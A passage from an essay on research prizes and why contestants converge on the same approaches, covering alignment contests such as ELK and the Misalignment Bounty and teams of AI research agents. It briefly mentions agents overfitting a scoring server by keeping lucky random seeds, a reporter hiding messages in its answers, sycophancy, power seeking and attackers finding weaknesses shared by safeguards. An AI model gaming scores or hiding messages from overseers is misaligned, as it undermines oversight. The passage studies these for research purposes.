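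Akcigit and Liu's case for reporting failures is compatible with this because in their model a failure is conclusive, while in Zollman's it is weak evidence that may be due to chance. Publishing failures is therefore most useful when they are conclusive. Otherwise, contestants may all abandon an approach because of the same few unlucky attempts.

### When the effect disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of assumptions. Zollman had set the success rates at 50% for the old treatment and 50.1% for the new one, and had each researcher run 1,000 trials per round. These rates are so close that a batch of 1,000 trials of the new treatment has about a 46% chance of producing fewer than 500 successes, which makes the better treatment look worse.

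If the new treatment succeeds 51% of the time, the chance of a misleading batch falls to about 25%. With ten researchers, the ring is then less than two percentage points more reliable than the fully connected group. If the treatment succeeds 52.5% of the time, the chance of a misleading batch is about 5%, and Rosenstock and colleagues found no difference in reliability.

The effect also shrinks as the group grows. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and the ring 100% of the time. But the fully connected group took 20 rounds on average, and the ring took 1,977. An organiser with a deadline would be unlikely to accept that delay for a gain of less than one percentage point.

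Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, small batches of data or little difference between the options. In their results, the ring was slower but never did noticeably worse in the end. They also doubt that withholding data is the best remedy when good data are already scarce. Stubborn researchers, or those who deliberately keep testing unpopular options, can prevent a group from abandoning an option too early while everyone still sees all the evidence. A community can also require more data before it accepts or rejects a theory.

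Experiments with people give the idea some support. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews several in which groups searched for the best option among many. He reports that limiting what participants could see sometimes improved the group's performance by making their choices more varied. In one, a 2008 study by Mason, Jones and Goldstone, less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches. Zollman concludes that diversity has little benefit when a problem is easy, because people are likely to solve it on their own.

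Many open research problems are hard in this sense, since attempts are expensive and a failed attempt may be only weak evidence against the approach. But Zollman's model has only two options, and a researcher in it gains nothing from being the only one to try an option. A contestant who could win a prize with an unpopular approach has a reason to persist with it that the model's researchers lack.

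### When the literature covers only some approaches

Published evidence can also narrow a search by making one option look safe. The economists Hoelzemann, Manso, Nagaraj and Tranchero call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. In an online experiment, they found that groups could do worse with accurate data about a good but suboptimal option than with no data.

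Suppose there are five approaches. One leads to an entry worth £100,000, one leads to an entry worth £50,000, and the other three lead to worthless entries. Three contestants each try one approach, and the best entry wins a fixed prize. If they know nothing about the approaches and each chooses at random, the best entry is worth £63,600 on average.

Now suppose a published paper shows which approach is worth £50,000. If all three contestants use it, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. A contestant who switched to one of the other four would have only a one-in-four chance of finding the best approach, so all three use the published one. The organiser gets an entry worth £50,000, which is £13,600 less than it would have got on average without the paper, even though the paper is correct and each contestant is right to use it.

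With ten contestants, the paper would help. If they all used the known approach, each would have only a one-in-ten chance of winning, so they would instead spread over the other four approaches, one of which is certain to be the best. A larger field can therefore correct this crowding if only the winner is paid. It is less effective if contestants care about producing something respectable, as researchers who hope to publish their entries probably do.

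### How similar AI-generated ideas are

Contestants who ask the same AI model where to start share another source of ideas. Suppose the model suggests one approach 60% of the time and eight others 5% of the time each. Two contestants who ask it separately and take its first suggestion will choose the same approach 38% of the time. If the model suggested all nine approaches equally often, their choices would match 11% of the time.

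Using different models would reduce the overlap only if the models tended to give different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that a single language model tends to repeat itself on open-ended questions, and that different models often give similar answers too. In its best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers reportedly fell into just two groups.

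Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found them weaker than they looked. They recorded what each metaphor compared time to and grouped the answers using several statistical methods. None of these checks supported the claim that the answers fall into two groups.

Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection is that *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions. Any two proposals for finding longitude at sea will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer to an unrelated question, even if one uses a clock and the other the Moon. They attribute much of the measured similarity to this choice of comparison, though some similarity remained after they allowed for it. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse,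 whereas *Artificial Hivemind* had argued for changes to how developers train models.

Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real. The finding that prompts matter may be more useful to an organiser. A contestant can avoid much of the overlap by asking for twenty approaches and picking an unusual one instead of taking the first answer. Findings about metaphors may not apply to research proposals, since two proposals can share most of their wording while depending on different assumptions.

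### When competition pushes users apart

Contestants who know that their rivals use the same AI model have a reason to avoid its most obvious answer. Raghavan's *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) models people who compete using generative AI, where an answer is worth less to each person the more people give it. In equilibrium, their answers are less diverse than would be best for the group as a whole, but stronger competition increases diversity. Raghavan tested these predictions by having language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards only correct answers that no other player gives.

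A small example shows both effects. Suppose an AI model can produce two answers to a problem. Answer A is valid with probability 80% and answer B with probability 50%. Each valid answer earns £1,000, split equally among the contestants who gave it. Contestants can't coordinate, so each chooses A with the same probability. The last column gives the probability of choosing A that would produce the most distinct valid answers on average.

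| Contestants | Chance that each chooses A | Best chance for the organiser |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 62% |
| 5 | 64% | 53% |
| 20 | 62% | 51% |

With two contestants, each has a fair chance of having A to themselves and would otherwise share it with only one person, so both usually choose it. With five, A is nearly always crowded and B becomes more attractive. But contestants choose A too often however many of them there are, for the same reason as in the earlier examples of shared prizes.

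Raghavan also finds that the model that performs best alone may not perform best against competitors. In the example, a tool that always gives answer A scores higher in a test than one that always gives B. But if one rival already uses the first tool, a second contestant would expect £400 from using it too and £500 from using the other. A contestant who chooses a tool by its published test scores would miss this.

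Competition has these effects only if contestants can steer the tool or choose another one. If an AI model never suggests an approach, a larger reward for originality won't help contestants who rely on the model find it. Contestants must also realise that their rivals are using similar tools, which is harder to notice than a crowded field.

### Nine AI researchers on one problem

By 2026 AI systems could carry out whole research projects, including the choice of approach. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the same problem from alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem was how to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. People may one day face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method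 scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on the correct answers.

Each agent had its own workspace, where it could propose ideas, write code and run experiments. It could submit results to a scoring server as often as it liked, post findings on a shared forum and download the other agents' code. The agents cooperated instead of competing, so the experiment tests the effects of similar thinking without the incentives of a prize.

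Wen and colleagues gave one team of agents no guidance and gave each agent in another team a different, deliberately vague starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent was told to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another was told to consider giving some training examples more weight.

| Who worked on the problem | Score |
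|---|---|
| Two human researchers, seven days | 0.23 |
| Nine agents without separate directions | Just under 0.7 |
| Nine agents with separate directions | 0.97 |

The agents with separate directions took five days and about $18,000 to reach their score. To measure diversity, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current choices. Entropy is zero if all agents use the same family, one bit if they divide equally between two, and two bits if they divide equally among four. Separate directions prevented the quick fall in entropy seen in the unguided team, whose agents concentrated on a few families such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers.

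Several directions also produced good results. Five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored between 0.62 and 0.93, all well above the human result. One searches the strong model's internals for a signal that separates true answers from false ones. Another trains first on the examples the weak model is most confident about, then on all of them.

The unguided agents could have converged because they read each other's findings or because they were copies of one model. An earlier trial suggests that the shared model was at least part of the cause. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments began, and those ideas were also heavily biased towards self-training. Further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the bias but did not remove it.

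The agents did best when each had a full copy of everyone's findings in its own workspace, so easier sharing did not itself seem to be the problem. With a full copy, they could come across useful results by browsing, whereas with only a search tool they had to know what to look for.

The comparison included only one team of each kind, so some of the gap between 0.7 and 0.97 may be luck. The scores are probably also too high, because the agents could submit unlimited results and so tune their methods to the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On new problems, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a larger commercial model, they found no clear improvement.

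### When different starting points don't last

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found much less benefit from separate directions. Its teams of five agents, running on the newer Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard, and began with a survey of published research that other agents had prepared. Each method was scored on how far it closed the gap between the untrained model's behaviour and perfect behaviour.

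The agents mostly used one method for each problem. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. For power seeking, in which a model takes harmful actions to gain an advantage, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. The most common method differed from problem to problem, and Chen and colleagues attribute each one's popularity to its dominance in the literature.

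On two of the ten problems, the agents switched from their first choice to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it began to score better.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether ideas from human researchers would widen the search. The research problem was jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. They ran three kinds of team, seven times each. One kind received no human idea, another received one idea for all five agents, and the third received a different idea for each of the five agents.

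Teams with five ideas began with more variety than teams with one (1.9 bits compared with 1.5), but the advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, about what ten proposals from one family and one from another would give. The five ideas did not improve the scores either. The unguided teams finished with slightly higher scores, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

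The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why separate directions helped in only one of them. Wen and colleagues gave their agents vague directions, while Chen and colleagues gave each agent a complete proposal and told it to abandon the proposal if something else clearly worked better. The studies also used different problems. If one family of methods is best for jailbreaks, agents that can see each other's scores should converge on it, and little is lost when they do. Chen and colleagues' result is also better supported, because they repeated each condition seven times.

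The agents made progress despite converging. Across the ten problems, they reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Their best methods also beat the best of 30 ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed any. The comparison is uneven because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, but contestants would still have good reason to use such agents. If many did, an organiser could receive many good entries that relied on the same published method.

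Removing the shared sources may worsen results. On sycophancy, a team without the forum closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for a team with it. Among teams without internet access, one with the literature survey closed 29.4% and one without it closed 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than these differences, so the results only weakly suggest that the literature helped the agents even as it narrowed their choices.

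Chen and colleagues also tried rejecting obvious ideas on two problems. A separate AI judge searched the literature and approved a proposal only if it would surprise a researcher who knew the field. The share of the gap closed rose from 23% to 34% for sycophancy and stayed at 41% for power seeking. In simulated conversations that tested the same behaviours more freely, the surprising method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

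An organiser could screen proposals the same way before paying for the research, but would also have to compare them with each other, because the judge checked each proposal only against published work.

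## Open-entry prizes for alignment research

Chen and colleagues' AI agents mostly used whichever method dominated the literature, and people who enter alignment contests also draw on a small shared literature. Since 2017, several organisers have offered alignment research prizes that anyone could enter. The fullest account of how much the entries overlapped comes from a 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

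### The rules of the ELK contest

ELK is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, even when people can't check the answer. In the organisers' main example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. Its owners want it to tell them if someone has stolen the diamond and faked the picture.

The Alignment Research Center, which has no connection to the ARC Prize, organised the contest. In an earlier report, its researchers had proposed several ways of training a model to answer honestly. For each, they had also found a counterexample, a situation in which the model would still give wrong answers despite having the information to answer correctly.

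According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a training strategy earned $5,000 if it survived all the counterexamples published so far, even if it didn't solve the problem. The organisers offered $50,000 for an idea they had not considered, if it looked promising enough or if they needed a new idea to find a counterexample to it. Promising ideas they had already considered and new counterexamples could earn amounts in between.

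These rules gave contestants a reason to be original. Someone with a familiar idea that had a 40% chance of winning $5,000 would earn more on average from a new one that had more than a 4% chance of winning $50,000.

The rules did much less to stop contestants from duplicating each other's ideas. Any number of people could win, so a contestant usually lost nothing if a rival had the same idea. But if several entries shared an idea, the organisers could publish it, with credit, alongside a counterexample that every later entry also had to survive. The organisers had already paid four people a total of $11,000 for their existing proposals and added the relevant counterexamples to the list.

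### What contestants proposed

The Alignment Research Center had received 30 distinct proposals from 25 people by mid-January and paid $70,000 for the best of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest in February, it had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

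When the organisers announced the contest, they wrote that they had explored only a small fraction of a large space of possible strategies. Afterwards they reported that most entries used approaches they had also considered, and that they had "underestimated how much convergence there would be". But several entries contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to the organisers.

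The organisers sorted the entries into families. They call the part of the AI that makes predictions the predictor, and the part that answers people's questions the reporter. Their main worry is that the reporter will learn to say what a person watching the camera would believe. The nine main families were:

- Reward the reporter for answers that depend on what is really happening, beyond what the camera shows.
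- Train a reporter that is no help in working out what people will believe.
- Train a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI.
- Require the reporter's answers to change only slightly when the world changes only slightly.
- Penalise the reporter for relying on too many parts of the predictor.
- Compress the predictor's internal state so that it can answer questions but gives no clue to what people will believe.
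- Use the reporter to make changes inside the predictor, then check whether the resulting answers are plausible.
- Train a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors.
- Train the predictor to hand some of its work to a model of human reasoning.

The organisers described seven other kinds of proposal more briefly, including adding sensors, training in simulations and requiring several reporters to agree. All these groups together covered about 90% of the entries.

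### Why the proposals were so similar

The 90% figure doesn't show how crowded each approach was. The roughly 177 entries it covers could have been spread evenly, with about eleven in each of the sixteen groups, or half of them could have been in one group.

The organisers also grouped proposals by the counterexamples that defeated them, which produced broad families. Contestants who wanted the reporter to be useful to another AI assigned that AI different tasks: reconstructing the predictor's internal activity, predicting future observations, or attacking or defending sensors. The organisers grouped these proposals together because they faced the same difficulty. Sorting this way finds more repetition than Kornish and Ulrich's search for essentially identical ideas would.

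One contestant also disputed the sorting, arguing in the comments that the counterexample to their family of proposals did not apply to their own. An organiser replied that they might have misunderstood the proposal and asked for a more precise description.

The most obvious cause of the convergence is that contestants all worked from one report, which contained both the organisers' ideas and the reasons those ideas failed. The organisers also wrote in the rules that better training data alone was unlikely to solve the problem, and that they were most interested in strategies that examined the model's internal structure. This advice may have kept contestants from wasting time, but it also steered them towards similar approaches.

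However, there was no comparison group. The organisers could have given some contestants only the problem, and others the problem with the list of ideas and failures. If the first group's entries had been more varied, the list would be a likely cause of the similarity in the second group's. Without that comparison, there may also simply be few plausible approaches, which anyone who thinks about the problem for long enough will find. The organisers had already worked on it for about nine months, long enough to find most of the ideas a newcomer would think of.

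Some of the repetition was useful. The simplest proposals for making the reporter useful to another AI earned only honourable mentions, because the reporter could hide messages in the wording of its answers. Other proposals of the same kind included ways to limit these messages. They earned full prizes because the organisers had to make further assumptions to defeat them.

The contest was also meant to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and the organisers said they were not trying to reward only ideas that were new to them. Someone who rediscovers a known approach has made progress towards understanding the problem, even if the proposal contains no new ideas.

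### The AI Alignment Prize

An earlier series of contests, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019 and rewarded good work on any part of alignment instead of setting one problem. Scott Garrabrant won first prize in the first round for classifying the ways that optimising for a proxy can defeat the real goal (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, *Announcement*). The figures for all four rounds come from LessWrong, the forum where the organisers announced the results.

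| Round | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Average payment per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

(LessWrong gives the total as $50,000, but the four rounds add up to $60,000.)

The organisers did not report any duplication. Contestants were less likely to try the same approach when they could also choose different problems. The two first prizes in the last round went to a method for limiting an AI's side effects and to a series of essays about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

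Participation was a bigger problem. The average payment per entry rose more than fivefold, but the number of entries fell by three quarters. Commenters on *Announcement*, the post by Mowshowitz and Slepnev that closed the prize, suggested several reasons. One of the organisers thought the first rounds had benefited from novelty and the prize offered too little money and prestige. One contestant recalled being discouraged in the second round because the winners' work was more polished than anything they could hope to produce. Others felt most of the money went to professional researchers who would have done the same work anyway, although one winner replied that he had developed his idea in his spare time.

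These recollections come from a few people, but they fit the finding from TopCoder that contestants of middle ability put in less effort when they face more rivals. If newcomers drop out first, an organiser may lose the people whose training differs most from that of established researchers.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize and the Alignment Awards

In 2022, the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules and results. The organisers offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000, and received 50 entries in the first round and 49 in the second. Contestants could revise and resubmit a first-round entry, so *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues) counts only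 "over 80 unique submissions".

After the first round, the organisers published the winning tasks and warned that very similar tasks would not count as new unless they improved substantially on them. In the end they awarded eleven third prizes and no higher prizes, mainly because the tasks did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in the real world. They grouped the winning tasks by the likely cause of the failure.

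| Likely cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model favours memorised text over its instructions | 4 | Copying a sentence that contains a deliberate spelling mistake |
| The model does an easier task that resembles the real one | 4 | Completing "A beagle is not a type of…" with "dog" |
| The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading | 2 | Judging a bet after seeing only good bets that won and bad bets that lost |
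| The model imitates unwanted patterns in its training data | 1 | Rejecting a valid argument, as people often do |

Eight of the eleven winners fall under two causes. The organisers also noticed that the first three patterns recurred among the submissions as a whole, but did not say how often.

Even the organisers did not always classify a task the same way. In one winning task, the model was told to redefine π as 462 and then asked for its first digit. The organisers used this task in their announcement as an example of an easier task hidden inside a harder one, but listed it under memorised text in their later paper.

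It was useful to have several tasks with the same likely cause because results differed between them. For example, GPT-4 did well on one of the four tasks in the table's second row, where it had to identify which new fact would help answer a question. It had mixed results on another, where it had to break a repeating pattern. An organiser with only one of these tasks could have drawn the wrong conclusion about their likely shared cause.

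AI Alignment Awards invited entries on how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, and on how to design an AI that lets people shut it down. It offered prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000. It received 118 entries and announced seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000.

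The organisers asked for novel contributions but did not report how many entries repeated an idea. Two of the four winning entries on shutdown, by Elliott Thornley and Maximilian Snyder, both prove that an AI cannot have certain desirable properties all at once. Thornley then used his theorems to decide which property to give up and proposed a way to train an AI without it, while Snyder offered his result as a quick way to find flaws in other people's proposals. Whether these count as one approach or two depends on how finely the entries are sorted. Because both entries won, they are weak evidence about the other 111.

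Judgments of novelty depend partly on what the judges have read. John Wentworth, one of the judges, called an idea about the structure of human values "novel-to-me", and a reader then pointed to related work by Yoav Shoham. If judges don't know of earlier work, they may pay a novelty premium for an approach others have already tried.

### Contests in 2025 and 2026

The SafeBench competition, which closed in February 2025, rewarded new benchmarks for measuring or reducing risks from AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, it attracted nearly a hundred entries in four areas, and eight winners shared $250,000.

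The Misalignment Bounty drew almost three times as many entries for a small fraction of the money. In August and September 2025, its organisers collected examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) reports 295 entries and nine awards of $250 to $1,000, totalling $3,750. Contestants had to supply a prompt and a small test environment, which is usually much less work than building a benchmark, so the number of entries is a poor guide to how much effort a prize attracts.

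Novelty was one of the bounty's eight criteria, and the organisers told contestants to avoid well-known cases such as cheating at chess. Even so, two of the nine winning entries have nearly the same title, "o3 Number Guess" and "GPT-5 Number Guess". Turtayev and colleagues have published the submissions, including those that won nothing, so anyone could measure how much the entries repeat each other.

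In 2026 the Alignment Research Center launched a contest with a much more precise target. Contestants write a program that estimates a small neural network's average output from its weights, aiming to be more accurate than running the network on random inputs with a similar amount of computing. According to AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, software scores the entries, and the planned prizes for the final phase are $80,000 for the three best scores and $20,000 for the best algorithmic contribution. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* encourages contestants to use AI and describes the center's previous prizes as "either more pedagogical or less central" to its research.

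The two kinds of prize affect what contestants reveal. *A technique census of Phase 1*, compiled by a participant, covers only methods that contestants have published. It reports that another participant scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than that participant's own, nearly all of them undocumented. The census concludes that "score prizes reward silence" while contribution prizes reward publication. An update to the census by jamesrahenry (2026) adds fourteen topics that contestants posted after the first version's cutoff.

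Secrecy of this kind leads teams to repeat each other's work. As a remedy, OscarD (*AI safety prizes*, 2026) suggests smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners publish what they found. The contribution prize partly serves this purpose, but the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* reserve it for the method that most improves understanding, so it gives contestants little reason to report failed approaches.

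The organisers also plan to publish a taxonomy of the submitted methods. If it covers entries that contestants never wrote up, it will be better evidence of crowding than the census or the winners' reports.

The table compares the contests whose final results are known. The totals for the Inverse Scaling Prize and the Alignment Awards are sums of the announced prizes.

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Total paid | What the organisers reported about repetition |
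|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 99 | 17 | $60,000 | No count |
| ELK | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | Sixteen groups cover about 90% of entries |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | 11 | $55,000 | Three recurring patterns, no count |
| Alignment Awards | 118 | 12 | $66,000 | No count |
| SafeBench | Nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 | No count found |
| Misalignment Bounty | 295 | 9 | $3,750 | No count, but entries are public |

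### The cost of reading repeated entries

Duplicated research mostly takes up contestants' effort, but the organiser has to read the results. This matters in alignment research because few people can judge a proposal well, and contests take time from their own work. One of the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize wrote that running it mainly required time, and the organisers' time is also listed on LessWrong as one of the prize's two bottlenecks.

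The ELK organisers wrote that their standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. They assumed they had made mistakes but did not have time to correct them. Suppose a new idea takes three hours to judge and a repeated one takes an hour to recognise. If 177 of the 197 entries fell into sixteen groups, each with one new idea and the rest repeats, and the other 20 entries were all different, judging would take 269 hours. The organisers would spend 161 of those hours, or 60%, on repeats.

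Publishing a counterexample as soon as an idea recurs can reduce duplicated effort, because later contestants have to improve the idea or try something else. It also saves them time. But if the counterexample is wrong or applies to only some versions of the idea, publishing it could discourage people from pursuing a promising approach.

Other organisers divided up the reviewing. The Inverse Scaling Prize had 17 volunteer reviewers, and the Alignment Awards had a separate group of judges for the first round. The Misalignment Bounty ran each submission with an AI agent, then used a language model to check the logs for genuine misbehaviour before people chose the winners. A similar system could group entries that share an idea, but it would need to detect when a small difference makes one entry immune to a counterexample that defeats the rest.

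Automatic scoring removes most of the work of reading submissions, which is why the Alignment Research Center's 2026 contest could handle well over a thousand of them. It works only when the organiser can state the goal as a number. The organisers had no such measure for ELK, so they had to look for a counterexample to each new idea themselves.

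## Which results carry over to alignment research

Most of the models above make five assumptions: contestants share the same beliefs, everyone can recognise a success, only the first or best result has value, contestants want the cash, and the contest directs most of the effort spent on the problem. None of these assumptions fits alignment research exactly. Some of the differences make crowding more likely than the models predict, while others make duplication less wasteful.

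### What contestants believe

In Block's model, contestants agree on how likely each approach is to succeed. Alignment contestants come close to this, because they can read much of the field's work free online, and those in the ELK contest all worked from one report. With a fixed prize, disagreement is therefore less likely to lead them to try different approaches.

Alignment researchers disagree strongly about which problems matter. This disagreement can benefit a prize for good work on any part of alignment, but not a contest that sets a single problem.

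An organiser could also look for contestants who have read different things. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that research on AI safety and research on AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as discrimination, form two largely separate literatures. A contestant from the ethics literature may not know the standard approaches to an alignment problem, which helps if the organiser wants new ones, but may also not know why the standard ones fail.

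### Recognising a success

Most alignment proposals have no test comparable to the Board of Longitude's sea trial. The ELK organisers could only search for counterexamples, and failing to find one doesn't prove that a proposal works.

Contestants therefore have to consider which approaches the judges will recognise as well as which will work. Suppose approaches A and B both have P = λ = 1/2, and two contestants split the prize if the judges accept both entries. If the judges recognise every sound solution, a contestant whose rival works on A expects to win 21.9% of the prize by working on B and 18.8% by working on A, so they choose B. Now suppose the judges know A better and recognise 90% of sound solutions that use A, but only 50% of those that use B. With a rival on A, the contestant now expects to win 17.4% of the prize by working on A and 11.1% by working on B, so both work on A. The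 chance that at least one of them finds a sound solution falls from 43.8% to 37.5%.

A larger prize for B would split the contestants between A and B again, but it wouldn't help the organiser until they have a judge who understands B. With these judges, the chance of finding a sound solution and recognising it is 34.9% if both contestants work on A and 32.2% if one works on each.

Failures are also hard to interpret, because a training method that fails on one AI model may work on another. A failed attempt is therefore closer to the inconclusive trials in Zollman's model than to the proven dead ends in Akcigit and Liu's, which makes repeated attempts more useful. The theoretical models fit alignment research best when software can score the entries, as in the Alignment Research Center's 2026 contest.

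### When a second solution has value

In most of the models, the organiser has no use for a second solution, but in safety work one can be very valuable if it differs from the first. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) describes research on layers of defences around an AI model, such as classifiers and monitors, meant to block harmful behaviour even if the model is unsafe.

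Suppose a safeguard fails to stop 10% of dangerous requests. If a second safeguard also fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail on only 1% of requests. If they share a weakness, they may fail on the same requests, and up to 10% still get through. In general, if ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail is

0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Second safeguard | Fails alone | Correlation with the first | Both fail |
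|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weakness | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Partly shared weakness | 10% | 1/2 | 5.5% |
| Independent but less reliable | 30% | 0 | 3% |
| Independent and equally reliable | 10% | 0 | 1% |

A judge who tested each safeguard alone would prefer the second row to the third, even though the third lets through only slightly more than half as many dangerous requests. An independent safeguard could fail up to 55% of the time and still be at least as useful as the one in the second row.

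An organiser could choose the best safeguard first, then give a second prize to the entry that stops the most of what the winner misses. This would reward contestants for taking different approaches, whereas an ordinary second prize increases crowding in Letina and Schmutzler's model.

The 1% figure is too optimistic if attackers can choose their requests. Someone who makes 100 varied attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Safeguards whose failures look independent in ordinary tests may also share a weakness that only an attacker would find. The organiser would therefore need to test the combination against deliberate attacks. The argument is weaker for results that don't act as layers of defence, such as a definition or a theorem.

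### Replication and newcomers

Repeating somebody else's work can be valuable even if it produces nothing new. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person classified the papers, and the sample is small enough that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Even 28% would be low for a field whose results may influence whether a company releases a dangerous model.

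Suppose a published method has a 60% chance of being sound, and a replication succeeds 90% of the time if the method is sound and 20% of the time if it isn't. A successful replication raises the chance that the method is sound to 87%, and a failed one lowers it to 16%. Either result could change a decision about whether to use the method, but a prize for new approaches would pay the replicator nothing.

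Repeated ideas can also be useful when an organiser wants to train or recruit people, because a newcomer who works out a known idea alone has shown some ability. This was part of the ELK organisers' aim.

### Reputation and jobs

Contestants may care more about a job in the field than about the prize. Under the ELK rules, a familiar idea with a 40% chance of winning $5,000 was worth $2,000 on average, while a new idea with a 5% chance of winning $50,000 was worth $2,500. Suppose impressing established researchers is also worth $3,000 to a newcomer, and that the familiar idea does so 80% of the time and the new one 30%. The familiar idea is then worth $4,400 in total and the new one $3,400. If originality impressed researchers more, reputation would favor the new idea instead.

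Some contestants also want the problem solved, whoever solves it. In the first example of crowding, where two contestants competed for £100,000, switching from approach A to B cost a contestant £1,250 in expected winnings but raised the chance of a solution by 2.5 percentage points. A contestant who valued a solution at more than £50,000 would have switched. If contestants know what others are working on, crowding should therefore be less severe among people who enter out of concern about AI than among those who enter for the money.

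### Work outside contests

Employers and grant-makers direct most alignment research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, at 67 organisations. If each cost $100,000, the total would be $60 million a year. The six completed contests compared earlier paid about $700,000 in total over eight years.

Work already under way outside a contest affects what its organiser should want from it. Suppose two laboratories are already working on approach A, with P = λ = 1/2. A third attempt at A would raise the chance of a solution by only 1/16, so an independent approach would be a better use of a contestant's time if it had more than a 10% chance of success. But if the laboratories aren't competing for the prize, contestants have no financial reason to take account of them. They may all choose A, even if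 the contest would have been well balanced without the laboratories.

| Assumption | How alignment research differs | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants share beliefs | Largely true within one problem, less so across problems | More crowding when a contest sets one problem |
| Everyone can recognise a success | Often only the judges' opinion is available | More crowding on approaches the judges know, but repeated attempts are more useful |
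| Only the first or best result has value | Different safeguards, replications and trained newcomers also have value | Diversity is worth more, and some duplication is less wasteful |
| Cash is the reward | Reputation, jobs and concern about the outcome also matter | Could increase or reduce crowding |
| The contest directs the effort | Employers and grant-makers direct most of it | Contestants may crowd onto approaches that others already fund |

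### How concentrated the field is

Estimates of how much alignment researchers already cluster depend on what the surveys count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 about AI safety. Three of the 19 subfields account for 72% of these safety papers.

| Subfield | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
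| Interpretability (studying how models work internally) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising very capable models) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and their goals) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Control (limiting the harm a disloyal model can do) | 2 | 0.1% |
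| Twelve others | 435 | 19.9% |

The papers have the same Herfindahl index as a set divided equally among five subfields. The share of papers on agent foundations fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because other subfields grew much faster. The number of agent foundations papers rose from about six to about eight.

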